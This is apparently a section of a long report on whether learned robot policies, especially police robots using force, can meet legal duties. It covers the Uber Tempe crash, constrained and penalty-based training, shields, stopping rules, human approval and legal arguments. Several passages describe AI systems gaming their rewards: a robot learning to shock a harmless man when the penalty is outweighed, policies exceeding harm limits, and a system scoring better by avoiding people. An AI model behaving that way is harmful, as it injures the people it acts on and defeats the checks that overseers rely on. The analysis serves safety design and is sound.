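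When the robot paused but the images from the pauses were kept out of its memory, performance returned almost to normal. Making the time stamps run 50% fast, without any pause, reduced the successes to 18, and every failure was an early press. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time, so training rewarded a policy that relied on the clock.

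A police robot with this kind of memory could be dangerous in a standoff. If its training examples usually showed officers talking for three minutes and then using force, it might treat the passing of three minutes as a sign that force was due, even though the person had done nothing new. Waiting should be the safest option, but it would then bring the robot closer to using force.

Training the robot on examples with pauses did not fix the fault and made the robot worse at counting. Storing events in memory instead of evenly spaced images recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining, so the fault lies mainly in how engineers organise the memory. Deciding what counts as an event would be harder in policing than in a robot's task with a cube, because a man's silence for a minute may mean that he is calming down.

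### Losing track of a person: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did. The software had separate parts, rather than a single learned policy, to detect objects, classify them and predict their paths, with rules connecting the parts.

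The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Estimated her speed but predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed that she was not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Assumed again that she was not moving |
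| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between no movement and travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed that she was not moving |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her past positions. Without that record, it could not work out that she was crossing the road, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

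Uber added the one-second wait deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software suppressed braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Under the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before.

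The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so the case also shows the risk of relying on a bored person to correct a machine.

Uber later fixed these software design faults. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the classification changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere, and it removed the one-second wait. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber ran the simulation itself and knew which case the software had to pass, the result is better evidence of how the software would have handled this crash than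 of how it would handle other unusual situations.

A police robot could make the same mistake with a man who is backing away. If its software first classifies him as "armed person", then as "person with unknown object", and erases his history at each change, it will keep losing the evidence that he is retreating and may also lose the evidence that he has just put down a knife. An end-to-end policy has no such labels to switch between, but if it receives only two images, it has even less history to use.

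### Early assumptions in language models

A robot that talks to people would probably use a language model, and conversation makes reassessment a distinct problem because information arrives in pieces. For example, a dispatcher says that a man has a gun. Over the next few minutes, his sister explains that he collects replicas, he says that his hands are empty, and a neighbour says that nobody is hurt. The model has to revise its first impression after each statement.

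*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested models on tasks whose details came out gradually over a conversation. Models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The paper attributes this gap to wrong assumptions in early answers, which conflict with what the user says later. The models also gave too much weight to the latest message and forgot information from the middle.

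The comparison does not prove that answering early caused the low scores, because nobody assigned the models at random to answer early or late, and conversations that drew an early answer may have differed in other ways. It also leaves out four tasks in which the models nearly always answered at once. The models are from early 2025, and none was judging whether a person was dangerous. The comparison is still a plausible warning, because a dispatcher's first report is the kind of incomplete information that invites a wrong assumption.

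A year later, *SeDT* (2026) still treated the problem as unsolved and reviewed several remedies. Developers can train a model further on long conversations, but this requires suitable examples and must be repeated for each model. They can also present the conversation to the model again in a different form, or have one part of the system rewrite everything said so far as a single complete instruction for another part to answer.

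The last of these would suit a police system fairly well. Every few seconds, a fresh copy of the model could receive all the facts without the earlier conclusion and assess the danger again. If the fresh copy classified the man as harmless while the original still classified him as armed, the robot could hold back and consult an officer. The rewritten summary would also have to leave out the early assumption, because a fresh copy given a summary that began with "armed man" would probably make the same mistake.

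The models did much better when they answered later, so early commitment looks like a tendency of current models rather than an inherent limit. But a robot cannot always wait. If the man may be about to shoot someone, it has to act on a provisional judgement, and its designers have to make sure it can still revise that judgement.

### When the machine causes what it detects

Even a machine that responds correctly to every change can make an encounter worse, because the person is partly reacting to the machine's own behaviour. In the Czech ombudsman's account of the death in Olomouc, the patient began to spray the electrical wires when he saw the police. Similarly, a man who backs into a corner and raises his arms as a robot rolls towards him may look more threatening than he did before it moved.

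A simple model shows how this can build up. Let *s* be the robot's threat score, *b* the agitation the man would show if the robot kept away, and *g* the strength of his reaction to the robot. The robot approaches faster as its score rises, so each new score is

new *s* = *b* + *g* × old *s*

If *g* is between 0 and 1, the score settles at *b* / (1 − *g*). Suppose that *b* is 0.2 and that the robot uses force when the score passes 0.6. With *g* at 0.5, the score levels off at 0.4 and the robot does not use force. With *g* at 0.7, the score rises towards 0.67 and passes the threshold after six updates, even though the man was just as calm at the start. If the robot instead backed away as he became more agitated, *g* could be negative, and at −0.5 the score would settle at about 0.13.

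These numbers are invented, and real people react less evenly. Some would be calmer with a robot than with an armed officer, and others might ignore the robot. The model mainly shows that more frequent checks would not help. Each reading is accurate, because the man really is becoming more agitated, but the robot cannot detect that it is the cause.

A robot could find out whether it is frightening a suspect by stopping or moving back and observing whether he calms down. A policy trained only by imitation is unlikely to try this unless the demonstrators did. A policy trained by reward could learn to do it, but only if the simulated people in its training become frightened as real people do. If the simulated suspects attack on a fixed schedule whatever the robot does, the robot will learn to strike first.

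Any encounter involves some feedback, including one with a human officer. Designers decide whether the machine approaches by default, how quickly it moves, and whether it treats a person's reaction to it as evidence of danger.

### Encounters missing from the data

Driving again provides the clearest evidence of a gap in training data. Careful drivers rarely brake for a stationary car directly ahead, because they have usually slowed down or changed lanes already. Cercola and colleagues point out that recordings of ordinary driving therefore contain few examples of this danger. In recorded scenes with a stationary object somewhere ahead, usually a parked car at the kerb, only 2.5% of the model's plans led to a collision with it. In simulated scenes with an obstacle in the car's own lane, 58% did. Testing on the recordings had therefore concealed the fault.

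A policy that uses no information about its surroundings can also score well in tests on recordings. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a simple planner that scored competitively on an earlier driving test using only the car's own motion and its navigation command.

Police records could have a similar gap. Suppose officers meet 1,000 shouting men with clenched fists in a year. They calm 950 of them by talking or waiting, and use force on the other 50. If the department keeps detailed reports and video only when officers use force, a developer who asks for training data will receive only those 50 encounters. A policy that learned from them would have no examples of officers calming a man by talking or waiting, even though that worked in 95% of the year's encounters.

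Departments could close much of this gap by also keeping footage of calm encounters, but they would have to include the stretches where little happens. The robot demonstrations that Zhang and An studied contained almost no idle time, so nothing discouraged the policy from treating a delay as progress. If an editor cuts 20 minutes of patient waiting from a training video, the video no longer shows the de-escalation that came before the arrest.

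Even complete footage would not show what would have happened if the officers had acted differently. In the 50 encounters that ended in force, perhaps 30 of the men would have calmed down if the officers had waited another minute, or perhaps none would have. An officer's decision to use force also does not prove that force was necessary, and a policy trained to imitate officers copies their unlawful force as closely as their lawful force.

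Any policy learned from records has this part of the problem, whatever its design. Experiments can reduce it a little. The Chicago training trial suggests that officers could have avoided a good deal of force, but it could not show which encounters would have ended without force, which a developer would need to know to label the examples correctly.

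## Building the duties into a system

A robot that keeps shocking a man after he drops his knife may be doing what its training rewarded. To prevent this, engineers can change the reward, add separate software that overrules the learned policy, or have a person approve each use of force.

### Changing what training rewards

#### A penalty for force

The simplest method is to take away points during training when a robot uses force. Suppose a man refuses to leave a station waiting room at closing time, and that talking gets such people to leave within ten minutes 60% of the time, while an electric-shock device gets them out 95% of the time. Shocking him would be unlawful because he is no danger to anyone. In training, the robot gains points if he leaves and loses points if it shocks him.

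| Reward | Penalty | Average score for talking | Average score for shocking | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 60 | 75 | Shock him |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 55 | Talk to him |
| 200 | 40 | 120 | 150 | Shock him |

The penalty works only while it is more than 35% of the reward. A penalty of 40 is enough when the reward is 100. But if the supplier later doubles the reward because station managers complain that the robots are slow, and leaves the penalty at 40, the robots go back to shocking people.

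Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to using fixed penalties to enforce requirements meant to be non-negotiable. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest.

They also show that sometimes a penalty of any size gives the wrong answer. In their example, the task is to make cos *x* as small as possible, for *x* between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. With a penalty of *c* × sin *x* in place of the limit, the best *x* is 90° for every *c* below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0° for every *c* above 1, which is needlessly cautious. A robot trained with penalties could jump from using far too much force to never protecting anyone, with no setting in between.

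#### A limit on average harm

The usual alternative is a constrained decision process. The policy must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected harm within a budget:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *c*ₜ is the harm at that step, *d* is the budget, and E means the average over many encounters. Designers can set a separate budget for each kind of harm, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes. Training often enforces the budget with a penalty that rises while average harm is over *d* and falls while it is under.

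The discount γ, a number at or just below 1, makes later steps count for less. A common value is 0.99. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 500 steps in ten seconds, so harm ten seconds ahead would count for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, of its full weight. A designer who copied the usual value could train a robot to give weight to the harm from the first shock but almost none to the harm from the fifth.

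A more basic problem is that the budget applies to an average. Suppose the limit in the waiting room is one shock for every ten people. Under the policy that clears the room most often within that limit, the system talks to nine people and shocks a tenth, chosen at random. This policy meets the limit but violates Brehm's duty to individuate force, because the system shocks that person without assessing them individually.

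Setting *d* to zero would fix this in theory, because harm cannot be negative and so averages zero only if practically every encounter has none. But a robot that may never cause any harm cannot protect the nurse in the hospital corridor from the man with the knife. Designers would have to count only unlawful force as harm, and somebody would then have to decide which force in the training encounters was unlawful.

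Trained policies also exceed their limits. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested driving policies trained by a standard constrained method with a cost limit of 25 per drive. In simulations with light, medium and heavy traffic, the policies exceeded that limit in 18%, 33% and 39% of drives. In medium and heavy traffic, at least 26% of drives had a cost above 100, so the average cost must also have exceeded the limit.

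One likely reason is that these simulators penalize a collision only when it happens, so the policy gets no direct warning. Tetteh and Fleming added scores from a model that compares each image with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. In heavy traffic, the share of drives with a total penalty above 100 fell from 32% to 19%, but in light traffic it rose from 14% to 33%. In a separate racing simulation, they found no sign that the scores rose before a crash.

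Some of the gain in heavy traffic may have come from driving less. The share of drives with no harm and very little reward rose from 5% to 29%. A police robot could likewise improve its record by keeping away from people who need help.

Results for robot arms and household robots are better but still well short of a guarantee. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the constrained method to a vision-language-action model in simulated homes. The robot received penalty points for violations such as getting stuck in corners, damaging fragile objects and touching a lit stove. It received 84% fewer points than the best earlier method and completed slightly more tasks. It still averaged 1.85 points per attempt when searching for an object, 0.37 when picking one up and 8.08 when doing both.

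*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) measures safety by the worst moment instead of the sum of harms. The system learns to estimate, for each situation, the smallest safety margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from then on. Training rewards only the task when that margin is comfortable and only getting back to safety when it is not, so no task reward can outweigh a risk the system has detected. This suits the law better than an average does, because a court examines the moment someone was hurt.

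Across five simulated tasks, ShieldVLA cut safety costs by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA. But even in the best task, the robot reached its goal without a violation only 68% of the time. Changing the colours in one navigation task raised SafeVLA's average cost from 14.6 to 22.6 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 7.8. Tayal and Nambi have yet to test the method on a physical robot.

#### Life before the task

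Under a strict ordering, the system first compares its options by the chance that someone dies and considers the task only to break a tie, so it never accepts a higher risk of death to complete the task. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states this idea as an axiom called "Safety First", under which an option with any chance of the critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every option without one. In the paper's worked example, a planner gives up a large reward to take a safer path and goes for the reward only when both paths are equally safe.

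This rule deals well with the thief and the laptop, because the robot would not shoot him however large the reward for an arrest. Engineers can also train for it, since Skalse, Hammond and colleagues proved in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that their learning methods converge to policies that are optimal under such an ordering.

Followed literally, however, the rule would stop the robot from responding to calls at all. Driving to a report of shoplifting carries a slightly higher risk of killing a pedestrian than staying put, so the robot would stay put without ever taking the shoplifting into account. Some methods therefore treat nearly equal risks as equal. Someone must then choose how large a difference to ignore, and the law sets no number for that either.

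The ordering also depends on the robot's estimates. If the robot misidentifies a phone as a gun, the priority on protecting life may cause it to shoot.

### Software that can overrule the policy

*VLSA* (2025) argues that safety learned through rewards remains a "soft objective" because nothing enforces it while the robot is running. The paper proposes a separate layer that checks the robot's actions against explicit constraints.

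#### The ethical governor

The idea predates today's learned policies. By 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech had built a prototype called the ethical governor, funded by the US Army and named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The prototype sat between a simulated military drone's controller and its weapons, and any decision to fire had to pass through it.

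The governor turned sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a hospital". It first blocked any attack that was prohibited, then any that the drone's orders did not require. For the remaining attacks, it searched for a weapon and release point that would keep the expected damage acceptable. In one demonstration, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor stopped it from firing because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, the governor chose a bomb position that spared a hospital and a block of flats but might have killed people in a taxi.

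Parts of this design would suit the police. The governor repeated its checks for each proposed action, showed the operator which rule had blocked an attack, and required special permission from two people to change the permanent legal rules. A police force could require the same permission for changes to a robot's threshold for using force.

But the governor applied the law of hostilities. It started its search with the most effective weapon and moved to a weaker one only if the damage would be too great, whereas a police version would have to start with the least harmful option likely to work. Arkin's team also assumed that the drone could tell combatants from civilians accurately and measure its own uncertainty, but most of the difficulty in police work is identifying the threat.

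#### Shields

Arkin's governor applied hand-written rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed generating this kind of monitor, which it called a shield, automatically from a formal statement of what the machine must never do. Some shields replace a forbidden action with a permitted one, while others give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from.

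*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review, explains how a shield can give an absolute guarantee. The software works backwards from the states in which harm has occurred, marking every state from which events could force that harm whatever the machine did. It then permits only actions that avoid the marked states. In a simulated delivery task, a drone with such a shield never crashed, even during training, although another drone was trying to hit it.

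An absolute shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, whatever the people nearby might do. A man standing next to a moving robot might throw himself in front of it, so the shield would forbid almost any movement near him. The alternative is to permit an action if the chance of harm over the next several steps can still be kept below a threshold. However, this version can approve the same small risk repeatedly. If a robot takes 30 separate 1% risks of seriously injuring someone, the chance of at least one serious injury is 26%.

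A shield cannot help when every action is unsafe, as is often the case in police emergencies. In the hospital corridor, shocking the man might kill him, but waiting might kill the nurse. The review's practical advice for such cases is to lower the safety requirement. A shield is better at enforcing narrow prohibitions that leave the robot a harmless alternative. It could stop a robot from aiming darts at a person's head or firing into a space its camera cannot cover. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the shield's model of the world is accurate, and according to the review, a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

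Intervening can also make a robot's control policy less reliable. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) studies a filter that changes the robot's chosen action as little as possible to keep it clear of any perceived obstacle. Each correction may put the robot somewhere its human demonstrators never took it, so the paper proposes collecting more varied demonstrations. A police robot would need similar training in what to do after a filter stops it from grabbing someone.

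#### Backup controllers

Sometimes blocking one action is not enough, and a backup controller has to take over. This is a short program, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, that might brake a car or land a drone. On a police robot, it could switch off the current, lower the weapon, hold position and call an officer.

The switch has to happen while the backup can still prevent the harm. The school drones described earlier would need about 25 metres to stop from full speed, so a monitor that detected only at ten metres that the drone was heading for the wrong boy would be too late. It would have to hand over before the drone came within 25 metres of him, and two metres farther away for every tenth of a second that the handover took.

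Stopping is also not always safe. If a robot is holding a struggling man at the top of a staircase, letting go could kill him. If it is standing between a gunman and a classroom, it should probably stay there. Designers can write a different backup for each situation, but this makes the backup less simple because the robot then has to recognise which situation it is in.

#### A deadline for stopping

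Engineers can write the duty to stop force as a rule in temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events. In words, whenever there is no threat, force must stop within half a second. In symbols:

□(¬threat → ◇≤0.5 ¬force)

The square means "always", ¬ means "not", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at some moment in the next 0.5 seconds".

Rules of this form are routine in other fields. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) includes a rule requiring a computer to close every file within five seconds of opening it. The rule is pending until the deadline, and if the file is still open then, the violation is permanent. *Temporal Property-driven Design Space Exploration with Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a monitor for a pump that must shut down when methane reaches a dangerous level. The monitor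 stores the time of each trigger and reports any late response. A police robot's monitor would have to act before the deadline, because reporting afterward that the current stayed on too long would not protect the man.

The rule as written has a loophole. It requires only a moment without force in each half-second, so a device that paused for an instant and then resumed would comply while shocking an unarmed man indefinitely. A better version is

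□(■≤0.5 ¬threat → ¬force)

where the filled square means "at every moment in the last 0.5 seconds". If there has been no threat for half a second, there must be no force. When the man picks his knife up again, the rule permits force again. Designers would also want a separate rule against starting a new discharge when there is no threat, because this one leaves a half-second gap.

The more serious difficulty is that the monitor cannot check whether the man is a threat, only whether the robot's software currently classifies him as one. Suppose he drops the knife, a trolley hides it as it falls, and the software takes four seconds to detect that his hands are empty. The current could then run for 4.5 seconds after the threat ended, and the log would still show full compliance. The actual limit is the detection time plus the half-second, so there is no limit if the software never detects the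 change.

Designers can reverse the default, so that force stops unless the software has confirmed a threat in the last half-second. If the camera loses sight of the man's hands, the current shuts off. This fits the law better, because the state has to justify force for as long as it continues. But a passing trolley could block the camera and cut the current while the man is still attacking the nurse.

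The strongest guarantee comes from a rule that requires no judgement about the man. A five-second limit on any single discharge needs only a clock and a reliable switch. It would have shortened all three shocks in Olomouc, though it would not have made the first five seconds of any of them lawful.

### Human authorisation

Requiring a person to approve each use of force addresses the risk that the software misjudges the threat. It also comes closest to what Brehm thinks human rights law demands. How much protection it gives depends on whether the person has the time, information and willingness to reject the software's assessment.

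#### Time to decide

Suppose video takes 0.3 seconds to reach an operator, the operator takes two seconds to understand it and decide and 0.5 seconds to press a button, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to get back. The total delay is three seconds. That hardly matters in the waiting room, but in the hospital corridor a man two metres from the nurse could reach her in about one second.

An operator who has been watching from the start can respond much faster, as officers already aiming at a suspect did in the experiment described earlier. But this requires one attentive person for every robot, and that person may stop paying attention, as the operator of the Uber car in Tempe did when she looked at her phone.

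With a three-second delay, an operator may approve force against a man who has already dropped his knife. The robot therefore has to check the scene again before it acts, even with a valid approval.

#### What the operator sees

The robot's software controls where the camera points and may draw a box around an object and label it "gun, 94%". An operator who joins late will not know what led up to a movement that looks threatening, so operators need footage of the preceding minutes and the sound as well as the latest image. They also need whatever people at the scene know, such as a nurse's warning that the man on camera is a heart patient.

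#### Deference to the machine

People often defer to a machine even when they have time to think. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone campaign. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then said how they thought one image had been marked, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

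People could deliberate for as long as they liked, but when the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision about whether to kill in 62% of cases. Their identifications were right 72% of the time before the robot gave an opinion and 54% of the time after it disagreed.

The experiment did not try to reproduce real military targeting. The participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. They were also unsure of their own answers, which makes deferring more reasonable. A trained officer looking at clear video would probably defer less. But the result casts doubt on the popular remedy of having operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because the participants did this and still deferred.

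In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, people who received ethical advice from a robot often questioned its moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. This is compatible with the contrary result of Holbrook's experiment, because the field study relied on people's written accounts of their reasons and concerned moral questions, on which many people think a computer has no standing. An operator who sees "gun, 94%" has to accept or reject a factual claim, which is closer to the task in Holbrook's experiment.

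Suppose the software mistakes a phone for a gun, and an operator working alone would recognise the phone 72% of the time. If operators deferred to the software in 62% of disagreements, they would stop only about 27% of the mistaken shootings (0.72 × 0.38). The true figure would probably be higher, because participants deferred less often when they had first seen civilians or had been right. A police force that assumed its operators would catch 72% of the software's errors could still be badly wrong.

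#### One approval for a changing encounter

An operator's approval covers only the facts it was based on. A robot with permission to "use force as needed" against a man would be an autonomous system for the rest of the encounter. It could fire after the danger had passed, as Murphy did in the Eastep case, but without anyone having judged the later force.

A useful approval would be narrow. It might permit one discharge at one man, within three seconds, while he is still holding the knife. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents in general, a term it uses broadly enough to include drones and robots. Software would check an agent's legal authority at the time of each act, and the person responsible could revoke that authority.

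The robot would still have to detect whether he was holding the knife, so the approval has the same weakness as the stopping rule. Designers can limit the damage by letting the robot cancel an approval but never extend or renew one. A mistake about the knife might then cause one needless shock, but a second would require another human decision.

#### Dividing the work

Many designers would have the machine handle sensing and movement and leave only the decision to use force to a person. This makes sense because software can keep a drone steady or follow a man through a crowd better than most people can, and an operator who is not steering can focus more on the man.

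However, a robot's movement affects whether force becomes necessary. If its approach provokes an attack, the operator may correctly approve force that a better approach would have avoided. The person in charge should therefore also control how close the robot may go and whether it may block an exit. Separating movement from force makes no sense for a drone that rams people, because it uses force by moving into them.

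Stopping force should be easier than starting it. Starting could require both a person's approval and the monitor's permission, while either the person or the monitor could stop it alone. The robot in the earlier timeline could switch off its current 0.30 seconds after the knife fell, and it should not have to wait three seconds for a person to agree.

Requiring two approvals will sometimes leave a victim unprotected, and in a sudden knife attack a remote operator will usually respond too late. But even without permission to use force, a robot can sound an alarm, shine a light or drive between the attacker and the victim. It can stay there and take the blows while the operator decides.

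## Arguments over whether learned policies can meet the duties

A person who approves each use of force can supply judgement that a police robot lacks. It is less clear whether a robot could ever lawfully use force without that person's approval. Lawyers, philosophers and roboticists have argued about this for more than a decade, mostly in the context of war. *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement* (Spagnolo, 2017) reported that very little of the debate had dealt with human rights law. Some of the arguments first made about war become stronger or weaker when applied to the police.

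### The argument from inability

1. Force is lawful only if whoever applies it has judged the person's behaviour in context and, where possible, tried talking first.
2. Machines cannot do this well enough.
3. Therefore a machine that applies force by itself will often do so unlawfully.

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, applies this argument to policing in detail. A machine and an officer can both see a gun, but tone of voice, facial expression and posture mean different things in different settings. An officer can relate to a suspect as a fellow human being, which helps the officer work out what the suspect intends. In 2025, Human Rights Watch added the example of demonstrators, who may carry mock weapons or wear gas masks as part of their message, and may push and shove without being violent. If two of them are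 fighting, one may be acting in self-defense.

The first premise is sound as a claim about what a decision must take into account, but not as a requirement for a human state of mind. Human Rights Watch accepts that the law does not require compassion, though it thinks compassion helps officers to hold back. A machine that reliably distinguished the attacker from the person defending himself would have made the judgement the law requires, however it did so. Human Rights Watch replies that a machine could not predict other people's emotions because it has none. This reply is weak, because nurses who have never had a psychotic episode can learn to recognise the start of one.

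The second premise combines claims about present technology with claims about any machine that anyone could ever build.

| Claim | Applies to | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Machines may miss clues such as tone of voice | Present machines | Plausible, and developers can test it |
| They cannot talk someone out of violence | Present machines | Nobody seems to have tested it with armed people |
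| Designers cannot prepare them for every situation | Any machine | True, but also true of police training |
| They will never read people as well as people do | Any machine | A prediction that no test could prove |
| They cannot grasp what a life is worth | Any machine | Perhaps true, but relevant only if lawful force requires it |

In 2014 Human Rights Watch saw little prospect "at present" of a machine that could talk someone down. It wrote almost the same thing in 2025, although conversational AI had improved greatly in between. AI's success at persuading calm people does not show that it could calm a frightened man with a knife, but anyone who repeats a claim about present technology needs new evidence for it.

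The claim about unforeseen situations has changed more. In 2014 it was that nobody could pre-program a robot for every situation, because nobody can foresee them all. A learned policy generalises from examples, so it does not need a separate instruction for each situation. The 2025 version adds that training data also limit such a system. Officers also meet situations their training left out, but they can draw on a lifetime of dealing with people outside police work. The driving model that detected a stopped car but failed to brake shows how badly a policy can perform when its training data contain few examples of a danger.

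The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, argues that people have access to the "qualitative value of human life" because they have known loss and are mortal themselves. If he is right, no machine could weigh a life when deciding whether force is proportionate. However, human rights law already settles the most important comparison by allowing lethal force only against a danger to life or limb. The remaining decision is partly an estimate of risk, which does not obviously require mortality, and partly a choice about how much risk a victim should bear to spare an attacker. People could make that choice in advance and give it to the machine as a setting, but they would be making it without knowing anything about the victim or the attacker.

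The evidence supports the second premise fairly well for today's machines, but extending it to all possible machines is a forecast. Critics can oppose using such machines now without relying on that forecast, because General Comment 36 requires the state to establish that an autonomous weapon would comply with the right to life.

### The argument from discretion

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) drew on administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions, in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*. They were dissatisfied with a debate in which one side predicted good results from machines and the other objected to machines whatever the results. Lieblich (2016) presented the argument to diplomats in Geneva in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*.

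1. An official who uses state power against a person must consider that person's case at the time, and may not fix the decision in advance.
2. A machine's program or training fixes its response in advance.
3. Therefore a machine may not make the final decision to use force, even if it would decide correctly.

Lieblich defends the duty in the first premise by arguing that considering someone's case shows respect for that person and leads to better decisions over time, because nobody can foresee every complication. To apply the duty in war, he has to argue that an army fighting abroad has some of a government's responsibilities towards the people there. That step is unnecessary in policing, since an arrest is plainly an exercise of government power over an individual. The argument therefore applies better to police officers than to soldiers, for whom it was written.

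In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns compares the use of autonomous weapons to the mandatory death penalty. Under a mandatory death penalty, the legislature decides that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and the judge cannot consider whether a lesser punishment would be enough. Heyns notes that many people think such laws violate the right to life. He thinks the developers of an autonomous weapon do something similar, because they decide to kill on the basis of hypothetical cases.

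#### Does the law forbid deciding in advance?

Administrative law lets officials follow general policies. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), in which Britain's highest court allowed a ministry to keep a policy of refusing certain grants, provided it would listen to anyone with something new to say. Lieblich could reply that refusing a grant is much less serious than shooting someone, so the law should demand more individual attention before force is used. The comparison with the death penalty supports this reply.

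#### Does a policy that responds to new evidence escape?

The second premise is clearly true of a tripwire. A learned policy that stops the electric current when a man drops his knife is different, because its action depends on what he does. Some defenders of autonomous weapons add that the machine carries out its programmers' discretion. Lieblich replies that the programmers exercised that discretion too early, before there was any case to consider.

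He also denies that the commander who deploys the machine can supply the missing discretion. If she cannot predict what it will do, she is relying on its decision. If she can predict it exactly, he thinks the machine must be too simple to meet the law's standards. The second point is doubtful, because a commander could know that a robot will always switch off its current when a man's hands are empty, even though recognising empty hands in a crowded corridor is not simple.

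Lieblich argues more convincingly that a system can respond to evidence without questioning the rule that governs its response. A robot might learn to treat a blade held over someone on the ground as an attack, and to stop using force when the blade drops. If a paramedic knelt beside an injured man and took out a blade to cut off his jacket, an officer would realise that the usual rule did not fit. The robot would hold back only if its training had taught it that a uniform or an ambulance matters.

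Lieblich calls the missing ability metacognition, the ability to examine one's own thinking. He says his objection holds "as long as" machines lack it, so even this argument depends partly on technology. Engineers could build some of it, for instance by adding a second model that detects when a scene is unlike the training data and calls an officer. Lieblich anticipates this and replies that recognising a difficult case also takes discretion. He is right that this is a substantive judgement, but people can measure how well a machine makes it.

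Part of the argument therefore does not apply to a policy that responds to evidence. If the duty exists to produce good decisions, a machine that responded well enough to unexpected facts would satisfy it, although the failures described earlier suggest that current machines would not. Good responses may not be enough if the duty exists to show respect, and the objection then becomes one about dignity.

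#### Bullets and patrols

Critics object that the argument would also ban guns, since nobody can call back a bullet. Lieblich replies that almost nothing relevant can change between the shot and the impact, whereas an autonomous weapon may operate for a long time after anyone last exercised judgement. He accepts that landmines have the same fault, but thinks a commander will place a mine carefully because she knows it cannot exercise judgement. If a machine seems able to, she may stop exercising her own judgement.

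This reply is useful because it makes the objection a matter of degree. An officer who approves one discharge at one man within the next three seconds leaves little time for the facts to change, whereas an officer who switches on a robot at six in the morning and lets it patrol a station all day has not considered the case of any particular person it might act against.

### The argument from dignity

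Heyns divides the debate into whether machines can apply force properly and whether they should. He argues that they should not, even if they outperform people.

1. Everyone is entitled to be treated as an individual whose life has value, even when force against them would otherwise be lawful.
2. A decision to use force respects that value only if someone who understands it makes the decision.
3. Machines do not understand it.
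4. Therefore force chosen by a machine wrongs the person, however accurate it is.

Heyns's best argument for the second premise is a comparison with courts. He thinks that even if lawyers could not tell a computer's judgments from a human judge's, people would still refuse to let the computer sentence anyone, though they would let a judge consult it. He also stresses that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. He concedes that soldiers under attack rarely get that chance. But people plead with police officers, explain themselves and surrender every day, so losing it would matter more in policing than in war.

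#### The lives that accurate machines would save

The hardest objection to the conclusion is that people would die because of it. Lieblich points out that anyone who objects to machines regardless of results must prefer more deaths to fewer in some cases. If officers would wrongly kill ten people a year and machines only two, banning the machines would lead to eight more wrongful deaths a year.

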